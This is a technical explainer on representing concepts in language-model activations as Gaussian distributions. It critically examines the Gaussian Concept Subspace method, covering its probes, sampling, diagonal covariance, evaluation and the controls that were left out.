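# Representing concepts as Gaussian distributions in neural network activations

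## What is a concept vector, and why replace it with a distribution?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work relies on the concept vector, a single vector that a researcher takes to represent something a person would recognise, such as joy, stripes or the past tense. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of vectors with a centre and a measurable spread. They named their method Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS). Other researchers fit Gaussians to other things inside a network and for other reasons, so the proposals are easy to confuse.

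### Activations, probes and steering

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector per token, called an activation. An activation typically contains several thousand numbers (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026) and can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

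The activation at the end of a layer is the state of the residual stream at that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's vector, and each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as input and adds its output back in. This is partly why adding a vector from outside is a natural way to intervene. The paper also points out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a concept such as joy to correspond to a single coordinate. If joy has a place in the space at all, it more likely lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

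A researcher needs examples to find such a direction. Zhao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write joyful and angry film reviews of about thirty words each. They ran the reviews through Llama-2-7B chat, an open model from Meta, and kept only the activation at the last token, which is commonly believed to collect information from all the tokens before it. Each review becomes one point, and the joyful and angry points form two groups.

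One way to get a concept vector from the two groups is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression, the version Zhao and colleagues use, the probability that a review is joyful is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h·w)),

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and h·w is the sum of their products. Training adjusts w until joyful reviews score near 1 and angry ones near 0, with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Geometrically, w stands at right angles to the flat boundary between the groups and points to the joyful side. Scaled to a standard length, it serves as the concept vector for "joyful".

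The mean-difference vector is the average activation on the joyful reviews minus the average activation on the angry ones, so it needs no training. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes both kinds of vector from just 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

The mean-difference method and the probe can give different vectors for the same data. Suppose the reviews vary a lot in how much they discuss the soundtrack, and this variation runs in a direction close to the line between the two averages. The mean-difference vector still joins the averages, but the probe's vector tilts away from the soundtrack direction because the tilted boundary misclassifies fewer reviews.

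Researchers use a concept vector either to detect the concept or to steer the model. For detection they take the product of the vector with a new activation and check whether it is large. For steering they change the activation while the model is running, and in the simplest form the new activation is

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the concept vector and α is the steering strength. Zhao and colleagues use a blend instead, h′ = (1 − a)h + av, after scaling v to match the range of h, so their rule slightly shrinks the original activation as it adds the concept. They prompted the model for an angry review and tried to make it write a joyful one.

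### Two forerunners

The concept vector in this form comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of, for example, striped images from those of random images. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses this vector to test whether stripes matter to the network's classification of zebras. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly along the stripes vector would raise the network's zebra score.

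A classifier will return a vector for any set of images, even one chosen at random, and a meaningless vector can still produce a score. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images, and ran a t-test on the resulting scores. They discarded the concept if the scores did not differ reliably from 0.5, the score expected from a direction with no consistent influence.

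TCAV therefore already produced hundreds of vectors for one concept, but Kim and colleagues used the repetition only for the scores and did not use the mean or spread of the vectors themselves. They were guarding against unstable scores. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same model and concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the concept vector itself as a random quantity with a distribution.

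In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) objected to the single vector for a different reason, which is that it assumes a flat boundary can separate examples with the concept from examples without it. A network that sorts images into tigers, lions, cows and zebras, for example, draws flat boundaries between these classes in its last layer, so training pushes the four classes to be separable by flat boundaries. But the network is never given the label "striped", and nothing in its training requires that a flat boundary can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

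Suppose tigers are at the top left corner of a square, zebras at the bottom right, lions at the top right and cows at the bottom left. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can classify all four animals. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the vector with a region. They assume only that examples with the concept and examples without it fall into distinct clusters. They find the region with a kernel classifier, which classifies a point by its closeness to labelled examples and so can draw a curved boundary. They replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. In their experiments, regions described the scatter of concepts more accurately than vectors did, though the stripes case itself is hypothetical. Regions are less useful than vectors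 for steering, because a curved boundary has no single perpendicular and so provides no vector to add to an activation.

### Two separate reasons for leaving the single vector

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the vector with a distribution. First, the vector changes with the data and the training run, which they present as a known defect of probes. Second, the representation of a concept may be "multifaceted", in which case it could take up several dimensions. They treat this second point as an assumption to build on.

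Either of these claims can be true without the other. Suppose that Llama-2 represents joy as a single direction. A researcher trains a probe on fifty joyful and fifty angry reviews, and by chance the joyful ones mention music more often, so the probe's vector tilts towards music. Another fifty of each tilt it towards something else. Repeating this a thousand times produces a spread of vectors, but all of that spread is sampling error around a single direction.

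Now suppose instead that joyful reviews come in two kinds, delight at a comedy and being moved by a drama, each with its own direction. The researcher trains on a million reviews. Penalised logistic regression has one best solution for a given dataset, and with that much data the solution hardly changes from one sample to the next. Every retraining returns nearly the same vector, somewhere between the two directions, so there is almost no cloud even though the concept has two dimensions.

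When retrained probes point in different directions, the scatter is good evidence that the estimate is unstable, but no evidence that the concept has several dimensions. More data or averaging over many runs fixes the instability, but neither will turn a concept with several dimensions into a single vector. To show that a concept has more than one dimension, a researcher could, for instance, remove the best direction and check whether a new probe can still distinguish joy from anger, or steer along different directions and check whether they produce recognisably different kinds of joy.

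Even the removal test is not conclusive, because the information that remains may be a second copy of what was removed rather than another aspect of the concept. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found that two standard methods identified different subspaces for gender in BERT, an older Google language model, and that a probe could read gender equally well from either.

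Whether one direction is enough also depends on what counts as a concept. Naowarat and colleagues note that earlier studies tend to find two-way distinctions, such as past versus present tense, along single directions, and many-way distinctions, such as part of speech, in subspaces of a few dimensions. "Joyful versus angry" is a two-way distinction, but emotion in general has more than two categories, so a researcher trying to represent it has good reason to expect more than one direction.

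### Clouds and subspaces

To picture this in two dimensions, we can plot each joyful review as a dot, using just two of its several thousand coordinates. The mean is the centre of the dots. The covariance is a small table that shows how widely the dots scatter along each coordinate and whether the two coordinates rise and fall together. A Gaussian with this mean and covariance is densest at the centre and thins outward in ellipses, which tilt when the coordinates are correlated.

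Ordinary distance is a poor guide to whether a dot belongs to such a cloud, since the cloud may be long in one direction and thin in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance. Say the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation. A dot three units to the right of the centre is then at distance 1, which is quite ordinary. A dot three units above the centre is at distance 3 and looks out of place.

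Many methods, including GCS, use a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets every correlation to zero. The ellipses can then stretch along the axes but cannot tilt. For example, if the corners of the square of animals are at distance 1 from its centre along each axis, and each group has variance 0.1 in each coordinate, a Gaussian with full covariance fitted to the tigers and zebras together runs along the diagonal between them. The middle of the tiger group is at a Mahalanobis distance of about 1 and the middle of the lion group is at about 4.5, so the Gaussian separates striped from unstriped animals, which no straight line could do. With a diagonal covariance, the Gaussian is circular and the middles of all four groups are at distance 1.35, so it cannot separate striped from unstriped animals.

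A linear subspace is a different kind of object. Naowarat and colleagues define a concept subspace as the span of a set of basis vectors, which is every point that can be reached by adding multiples of them. In the plane, the span of one vector is a straight line through the origin. The line has no width and no end, and a point is either on it or off it.

A Gaussian has a centre and a density that fades with distance from it. If its covariance has full rank, meaning that the variance is above zero in every direction, the density is above zero at every point of the space. The Gaussian in GCS has full rank, with as many dimensions as the activation and a separate variance for each. A Gaussian Concept Subspace is therefore a distribution of vectors around an average vector and, despite its name, not a subspace.

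In a middle case, the Gaussian is long in a few directions and very thin in all the others, so it nearly coincides with a flat sheet. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, treats Gaussians of this shape as affine subspaces, which are flat sheets that need not pass through the origin. This approximation depends on the shape of the covariance and does not hold for Gaussians in general.

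### What the Gaussian describes

In GCS, a concept vector is the weights of one trained probe. Zhao and colleagues train many probes for the same concept on different samples of the data and fit a Gaussian to the resulting vectors. The Gaussian is wider where the vectors vary more.

We can also fit a Gaussian to the activations of examples that have the concept. Each dot is then one joyful review, and the cloud is wide where joyful reviews differ from one another. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) does this with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. It gives each image class its own mean, uses one covariance for all classes, and assigns a new image to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) also starts from the activations of concept examples, but uses them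 to build a steering matrix, on the grounds that a single vector loses any structure the concept has in other dimensions.

A cloud of probes and a cloud of reviews have the same number of coordinates, but more data affects them differently. Training each probe on ten times as many reviews shrinks the cloud of probes, because the probes differ less from one another. Collecting ten times as many joyful reviews improves the estimate of that cloud's shape but doesn't make the cloud narrower. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a mathematical treatment, uses separate symbols for the mean and covariance of the concept vector, of the activations with the concept, and of the activations without it.

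The remaining option is to fit Gaussians to all activations without choosing a concept first. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) took 100 million activations from general text and modelled them as mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Somebody then identifies the concepts by looking at what the texts in each Gaussian have in common. Some Gaussians cover a broad theme such as films, and others a single word in different contexts. To find the Gaussian that matches a given concept, *MAxBench* takes examples with and without the concept and picks the Gaussian to which those with the concept belong much more strongly. A concept need not match exactly one Gaussian. In Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, emotions spread over several neighbouring ones.

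## How is a Gaussian Concept Subspace built?

Zhao and colleagues train a thousand probes for one concept, fit a Gaussian to the probes' weight vectors, and then draw new vectors from it. Their concepts are joy and sixteen everyday categories in four families: sports events (such as a motor race), populated places (such as an island), animals (such as a bird) and films (such as horror).

### The texts

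For each of the sixteen categories, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts. Each request was for at most 100 texts, because GPT-4o followed instructions less reliably when asked for more. The positive prompt for "bird" specifies 30 to 50 words on a bird's appearance, habitat, diet and behaviour, including the word "bird". The negative prompt specifies random paragraphs about animals but unrelated to birds. The resulting vector therefore separates birds from other animals rather than from all other topics.

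The positive and negative texts also differ in ways that have little to do with birds. The positive texts are supposed to contain the word itself and keep to a word limit, which the negative prompt lacks. For sports, the prompts ask for "positive samples" and "negative samples", and GPT-4o apparently responded to the word "negative" with bad news. Zhao and colleagues print one negative example for each of the four sports, and all four describe something going wrong, three of them at a marathon. The positive examples describe excited crowds, so a probe for "cycling competition" could do well only by telling good news from bad.

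A bias like this affects all 10,000 texts, so every probe learns it in much the same way. It shifts the mean of the Gaussian but barely changes the variances. Small variances therefore don't guarantee that the vectors represent the intended concept.

### From texts to a thousand vectors

As with the film reviews, Zhao and colleagues keep only the activation at each text's last token. They mostly use the second-to-last layer, because the probes worked better in deeper layers. In Llama-2-7B chat this is layer 30, and the activation has 4,096 numbers. They repeat the procedure with the larger Llama-2-13B chat and with Google's Gemma-7B.

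For each probe, the researchers draw 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts at random, then return them to the pool before the next draw. They test each probe on the 8,000 remaining texts, so no text seems to occur twice within a draw. If repeats were allowed, about 8,190 texts would remain on average.

Each text is used to train about 200 of the thousand probes, and any two probes share about a fifth of their training texts. The vectors are therefore more alike than they would be if each probe were trained on an entirely new dataset. Their variance also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples in a draw, as Wenkmann and Garreau proved for a special case.

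Training each logistic regression means finding the weights w that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)|w|²,

where n is the number of texts (here 2,000), yᵢ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives that text i is positive. The first part measures the probe's errors. The second part, called an L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of w, and Zhao and colleagues set its weight λ to 1.0.

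The penalty influences what kind of vector comes out. When it dominates, the weights stay close to zero, every probability stays close to one half, and the solution is approximately

w ≈ (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / 4λ,

where h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations on the positive and negative texts. This is the mean-difference vector on a smaller scale. With a weak penalty, the vector is free to tilt away from directions in which the texts vary for unrelated reasons, as in the soundtrack example.

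Whether a penalty of 1.0 is heavy depends on the size of the activations and on the software. Many programs add up the errors where the formula averages them, so with 2,000 texts, a setting of 1.0 in such a program is 2,000 times weaker than the formula implies. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which convention applies.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues scale each weight vector to length 1, which puts all thousand observed vectors on the surface of a sphere. The scaling does not change how a probe classifies anything, because their formula has no constant term and the classification depends only on whether h·w is above or below zero.

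### Fitting the mean and the variances

If the observed vectors are w₁ to w_M, with M = 1,000, the Gaussian has

μ = (1/M) Σ w_m and Σ = diag(σ₁², …, σ_d²),

where d is the number of coordinates and σⱼ² is the variance of the jth weight across the thousand vectors. The notation diag(…) stands for a diagonal covariance with these variances.

We can estimate the size of this cloud from the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For "bird", Zhao and colleagues report similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between observed vectors. When all vectors have length 1, the squared length of their mean equals their average similarity, and the variances of the coordinates add up to 1 minus that average. An average of 0.85 therefore gives a mean of length 0.92 and a total variance of 0.15. If that variance is spread evenly over 4,096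 coordinates, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.006, compared with a typical weight of about 0.014 in the mean.

The mean thus lies slightly inside the sphere, and vectors drawn from the Gaussian need not have length 1 either. Distributions made for unit vectors avoid this. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) uses one such distribution, the von Mises-Fisher, to model the differences between activations on contrasting texts. Its density at a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ m·x), where m is the average direction and κ sets how tightly the vectors cluster around it. Computing m only requires scaling each difference to length 1, adding them, and scaling the sum to length 1. However, κ is a single number, so the distribution is equally wide in every direction around m, whereas GCS allows a different width for each coordinate.

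### What "within 1σ" can mean

In the third stage, Zhao and colleagues draw 1,000 vectors "within 1σ" of the mean and treat them as representative of the concept. In some experiments they widen the range step by step to 5σ, assuming that vectors further out are less relevant to the concept. For a single number, "within 1σ" means at most one standard deviation from the mean, which covers about 68% of draws, but Zhao and colleagues do not define the phrase for a vector.

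One possibility is a Mahalanobis distance of at most 1. With a diagonal covariance, the squared distance of a vector v is

d(v)² = Σ ((vⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)².

Each term averages 1, so the sum averages the number of coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, so nearly every draw lies at a distance between 62 and 66. The share of draws at a distance below 1 is 68% in one dimension, 39% in two and about 2 in 10,000 in ten. In 4,096 dimensions it is effectively zero because the region around the mean is so small, even though the density is highest there.

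A program could deliberately place vectors at distance 1, but they would be nearly identical to the mean. For "bird", such a vector would differ from the mean by about 0.006, while the mean has length 0.92. Even at distance 5, the cosine similarity with the mean would be above 0.999, so there would be little point in comparing ranges from 1σ to 5σ.

The phrase more likely means that each coordinate is limited separately, so that vⱼ lies between μⱼ − σⱼ and μⱼ + σⱼ. An ordinary draw from the Gaussian would meet this condition in all 4,096 coordinates about once in 10⁶⁷⁹ attempts, so the program has to restrict each coordinate as it draws it rather than draw whole vectors and discard those that fail. If it truncates each coordinate's distribution at one standard deviation, the draws keep 29% of the original variance and lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 35 from the mean.

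The published similarities fit this second reading better. If the observed vectors have an average similarity of 0.85, vectors limited coordinate by coordinate should have a similarity of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the observed vectors. Zhao and colleagues report values above 0.93 and between 0.88 and 0.93, respectively. Unrestricted draws would give 0.85 in both comparisons. Vectors at Mahalanobis distance 1 would have similarities above 0.9999 with one another, which Zhao and colleagues would be unlikely to describe as "larger than 0.93". This argument uses only the published numbers. Checking the code, which Zhao and colleagues have released on GitHub, would settle the question.

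The code would also show how the program picks a value inside each interval, which matters for the wider ranges. If it uses a bell curve with the ends cut off, the draws keep 29% of the original variance at 1σ, 77% at 2σ, 97% at 3σ and practically all of it at 4σ and 5σ, so the three widest ranges give almost the same distribution. If it picks every value in the interval with equal probability, the variance is a third of the original at 1σ but more than eight times the original at 5σ. The two procedures give nearly the same similarities at 1σ, so readers can't tell from the published figures which one was used.

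### What the diagonal covariance leaves out

Zhao and colleagues set the correlations to zero to keep the model and the computation simple. A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, while the thousand observed vectors contain only about 4.1 million numbers.

We can still compute a full covariance matrix from the thousand vectors, but its rank is at most 999. After we subtract the mean, the vectors sum to zero, so the last one follows from the other 999 and they span at most 999 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 3,097 directions, so the matrix lacks the inverse that the Mahalanobis distance requires. The diagonal version avoids this problem because it estimates only 4,096 variances, each from a thousand values.

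What it loses is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that half the probes return the vector (6, −4) and the other half return (4, −6). The mean is (5, −5), and every vector differs from it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Each coordinate has variance 1, and the two coordinates always rise and fall together, so the full covariance is

| | first coordinate | second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **first coordinate** | 1 | 1 |
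| **second coordinate** | 1 | 1 |

The cloud of probes has a variance of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so it is a line. The diagonal covariance makes the cloud round, as it did with the tigers and zebras. Vectors drawn from the round cloud vary as much along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), even though the probes differed only along (1, 1).

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one runs along (1, 1), the same vectors have variance 2 on that axis, variance 0 on the other, and no correlation. The diagonal covariance is then exactly right, although only the axes have changed.

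This matters for language models because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a rotated copy of a model would behave identically. Penalised logistic regression gives rotated versions of the same probes for the copy, since its penalty depends only on the length of w. The mean rotates with them, but the diagonal covariance generally does not. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore yield Gaussians of different shapes for the same concept.

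In thousands of dimensions the distortion can be much larger. Suppose the probes differ only along ten directions, each of which mixes all 4,096 coordinates about equally. The diagonal covariance keeps the total variance but spreads it over the entire space, leaving only about 0.2% in those ten directions. Vectors drawn from this Gaussian are about as far from the mean as the probes are, but almost entirely in directions along which the probes don't vary. Zhao and colleagues do not report how strongly the coordinates of their observed vectors correlate, so we don't know how close their Gaussians come to this extreme.

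Collecting more vectors would not help, because a cloud that really is long in a slanted direction stays correlated however large the sample. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses diagonal covariances to describe the conditions in which an AI system may operate, but its justification for them applies only where correlations are negligible in the chosen coordinates. Diagonal covariances need less storage, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square.

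The choice of covariance does not affect the mean, so a researcher who only wants an average vector can ignore it. It matters when sampling vectors from the Gaussian or using it to measure distances.

### Shrinkage and low-rank covariances

Computing power is not the main obstacle to keeping the correlations. A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes up about 67 megabytes, and a researcher can draw vectors with the correlations of the observed ones without ever computing the matrix:

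v = μ + (1/√(M − 1)) Σ z_m (w_m − μ),

where each z_m is a separate random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula adds up the observed deviations from the mean in random proportions. In the example with two kinds of probe, every draw would lie on the line through (6, −4) and (4, −6), as it should.

The standard estimate of a covariance matrix recovers its eigenvalues poorly, according to *Covariance estimation* in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The eigenvalues are the variances along the long and short axes of the cloud. With few vectors in many dimensions, the largest eigenvalues come out too large and the smallest too small. In GCS, 3,097 eigenvalues come out as zero whatever their true values are.

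Training more probes would raise the limit on the rank, and the pool of texts allows a practically unlimited number of different draws. But each concept at each layer would need more than 4,096 probes to reach full rank, and many times that number for a good estimate.

Shrinkage is a cheaper correction. It lowers the largest eigenvalues and raises the smallest by blending the estimate with a round cloud:

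Σ_shrunk = (1 − a)S + a s² I,

where S is the full covariance of the observed vectors, s² is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the 3,097 zeros become a tenth of the average variance, and the matrix has an inverse. The long axes of the cloud keep their directions, so the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. One can also blend S with its own diagonal, which preserves the variance of each coordinate and weakens every correlation by the same factor. GCS is then the extreme case a = 1.

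The user has to choose the value of a. scikit-learn's *plot covariance estimation* compares three ways to choose it. The slowest is to try several values and keep the one that makes held-out data most probable. Ledoit and Wolf's formula computes the value that minimises the expected squared error when the sample is large. OAS, a refinement of this formula by Chen and colleagues, does better on small samples if the data are Gaussian.

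None of these reduces the storage, and a full matrix for each of sixteen concepts in each of thirty layers takes about 32 gigabytes. The same a also applies to the entire matrix, so a value large enough to fill in the empty directions flattens the directions in which the probes actually vary together.

A low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance needs much less space. It has the form

Σ = LLᵀ + D,

where L has a small number k of columns, each a direction in which many coordinates vary together, and D is a diagonal matrix with the variance left over in each coordinate. The two kinds of probe in the example need a single column, (1, 1), and no leftover variance. With sixteen columns in 4,096 dimensions, L and D hold 69,632 numbers, less than 1% of a full covariance. The inverse is cheap too, because the only part that is hard to invert is a matrix of size k × k.

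This form is practical even for far larger spaces. In *Linear Probes Can Guide* (2026), which presents a method for controlling generative models, some representations are grids of 16 × 16 × 1,024 numbers, and a full covariance would have about 34 billion separate entries. The method keeps the sixteen directions of greatest variance and assigns a single variance to all the remaining directions. When the remaining variance is the same in every direction, the model can be fitted directly with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the fit does not depend on the choice of axes. Giving each coordinate its own leftover variance, as factor analysis does, is more flexible, but the model then has to be fitted iteratively, and some dependence on the axes returns.

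The user again chooses the number of columns, k. If k is too small, some of the shared directions end up in the leftover part, where their correlations are lost, as they are in GCS. L starts to fit noise specific to the thousand probes if k is too large. A researcher can test for this by training a few hundred more probes on new samples from the same texts and checking which k makes the new probes' vectors most probable.

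## What did the original experiments show?

Zhao and colleagues tested GCS on Llama-2-7B chat, Llama-2-13B chat and Gemma-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are now old. They tested whether sampled vectors resemble the observed ones and classify texts equally well, whether related concepts get similar vectors, and whether the vectors can steer a model. They ran every test except steering on all three models and the sixteen everyday categories. They tested steering only on Llama-2-7B chat, with one concept, joy.

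### Similarities that follow from the arithmetic

For "bird", similarity is 0.8 to 0.9 between observed vectors, above 0.93 between sampled vectors, and 0.88 to 0.93 between an observed and a sampled vector. The pattern is much the same in all three models. Zhao and colleagues had reasoned that all three similarities should be about equal if sampled vectors represent the concept accurately. They treat the higher similarity among sampled vectors as a further advantage, because it means GCS produces more consistent vectors than training does.

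We can predict these figures without a language model. Each observed vector is the mean μ plus a deviation. The deviations of two different probes are unrelated on average, so the product of two observed vectors averages |μ|². The squared length of each vector is |μ|² + s, where s is the total variance. The average similarity is therefore

|μ|² / (|μ|² + s) = 1 / (1 + r), with r = s / |μ|².

Sampling within 1σ leaves 29% of the variance, so r shrinks to 29% of its value. For one vector of each kind, the similarity is 1/√((1 + r)(1 + r′)), where r′ is the smaller ratio. This is where the earlier predictions of 0.95 and 0.90 come from, and the same calculation works for any starting value:

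| Average similarity of observed vectors | r for observed vectors | r for sampled vectors | Predicted similarity, two sampled vectors | Predicted similarity, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 2.333 | 0.679 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The first three rows cover nearly the whole range that Zhao and colleagues report. The last row describes probes that barely agree with one another, but sampling still appears to double their consistency. The gain comes entirely from reducing noise, so it would be the same if the vectors represented nothing.

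The measured similarity of the observed vectors rises with depth, often reaching about 0.95 in the last few layers of Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a concept becomes more refined in deeper layers. That may be right, but they use the same penalty at every layer, and its effect depends on the size of the activations. If activations grow with depth, some of the trend could come from the penalty.

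### Accuracy on texts that shaped the vectors

Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors as classifiers, because a sampled vector could be close to the observed ones and still classify badly. They scored each observed vector on the 8,000 texts its probe had not seen, and each sampled vector on all 10,000 texts for its concept. Sampled vectors usually did as well as observed ones and sometimes better, especially at 1σ and 2σ. Accuracy generally fell as the range widened towards 5σ. They concluded that vectors nearer the centre represent the concept better.

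Zhao and colleagues tested the sampled vectors and the trained probes on different data. They used the full dataset for the sampled vectors because, they argue, those vectors were not trained on it. But a sampled vector is the Gaussian's mean plus noise, and about a fifth of the probes used to compute that mean were trained on any given text with its correct label.

A probe can be much better at classifying a text it was trained on. In Llama-2-7B, each probe has 4,096 weights but only 2,000 training texts, so as long as no activation is an exact linear combination of the others, some set of weights classifies every training text correctly, even if the labels are random. The penalty limits this overfitting, and for any given text, four-fifths of the probes were not trained on it, which reduces the advantage further. Any remaining advantage favors the sampled vectors.

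Sampled vectors also have a legitimate advantage. Averaging many probes cancels some of their individual errors, so vectors near the mean could well beat a typical probe on new texts. The published comparison mixes this benefit with the benefit of having seen the test texts. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two by building the Gaussian from 8,000 texts, training a single probe on the same 8,000, and scoring everything on the other 2,000. If that probe matched the sampled vectors, the gain would come from the amount of data and not from the Gaussian.

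The decline from 1σ to 5σ also has a simple explanation. Widening the range adds noise to the weights of a working classifier, and enough random noise makes any classifier worse. We would expect the same decline from adding noise to the weights of a single good probe.

Classification is also a lenient test of direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and direction separately in *From Stories to Features*, using newer Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 1,036 concepts, such as honesty, they had language models write stories that express the concept and stories that express its opposite. They computed mean-difference vectors from samples of different sizes. They measured classification by AUROC, the chance that a random story with the concept scores higher than a random story with the opposite.

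| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories per side, two vectors for the same concept point in quite different directions, yet both separate new stories well. Good accuracy for the sampled vectors in GCS therefore doesn't show that they point in the right direction.

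When Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,000 stories per side are split in half, the vectors computed from the two halves agree at 0.994 to 0.995. Zhao and colleagues' probes agree less closely, even though each was trained on 1,000 texts per side, twice as many as in each half. But the procedures differ in several ways. Scherbakov and colleagues compute mean differences instead of training probes, and they average activations over most of each story instead of using only the last token's.

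### Do related concepts get similar vectors?

Zhao and colleagues next asked whether the vectors reflect how people group concepts. For every pair of the sixteen concepts, they averaged the cosine similarity between 1,000 sampled vectors of one and 1,000 of the other. A grid of these averages shows four blocks of higher similarity in all three models, one each for sports events, places, animals and films, with the highest similarity in the sports block.

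In both Llama models, places and animals are closer to each other than other pairs of categories are. "Island" is more similar to "bird" and "fish" than to "insect" and "cat", and "bird" is more similar to "village" than "fish" and "cat" are. Zhao and colleagues think these patterns reflect human intuition about the real world. When they projected the vectors onto a plane using principal component analysis, concepts of the same category also appeared near one another.

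The similarity between the "bird" and "fish" vectors must come from something that distinguishes both sets of positive texts from their negative texts. It can't come from both concepts being animals, because the negative texts are about animals too. Features that birds and elephants share don't help a probe separate them, and they cancel out in a mean-difference vector.

Using the same negative texts for several topics can make their vectors similar even when the topics are unrelated. This is easier to calculate for mean-difference vectors than for probe weights. Suppose four unrelated topics have average activations p₁ to p₄, and their shared negative texts have average activation n. Suppose also that all five averages, measured from a common origin, have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The mean-difference vectors are then p₁ − n, p₂ − n and so on. Any two of them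 have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the −n, so the four topics would form a block in the grid.

Suppose instead that each topic's negative texts are an even mixture of the other three topics. The first vector is then p₁ − (p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/3, and the cosine between any two of the four vectors is −1/3. Changing only the negative texts therefore takes the same four topics from clearly similar to clearly dissimilar.

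GPT-4o's printed examples look more like the shared case. Marathons recur among the negative texts for sports, and those for animals include elephants, leopards and rhinoceroses, none of which is a positive concept in the study. However, an eagle, which is a positive concept, appears among the negative texts for "insect". A common tone could add to the similarity, because GPT-4o wrote bad news about sports and also about poached elephants, flooded roads and disappointing films. Vectors for quite different concepts may therefore all point partly away from bad news.

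The format of the positive texts could also contribute. For animals, places and films, the positive prompts within each category follow a similar template, while the negative prompts are requests for "diverse random paragraphs". The prompts for places and animals both begin with "Describe" and list physical features and surroundings to cover, which may partly explain why these two categories are close.

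Made-up categories would be a better control than random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so almost any shared component stands out against that baseline. The better control would apply the whole procedure to a group such as "violin", "tax return", "glacier" and "sandwich", with one pool of negative texts and one prompt template. If this group formed a block, the blocks in the published grid would not be evidence that the model represents the categories.

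Another control would use a network with random, untrained weights, and a third would replace the activations with simple word counts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of structure to which words appear together, so word statistics may explain much of it. Zhao and colleagues report none of these controls.

### The controls that changed a neighbouring debate

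Researchers have run controls of this kind on a related claim. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. A language model has one such vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it multiplies that vector with the final activation to score the token as a possible next word. Park and colleagues reported that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower concept, such as "mammal". They also found that the members of a category, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions.

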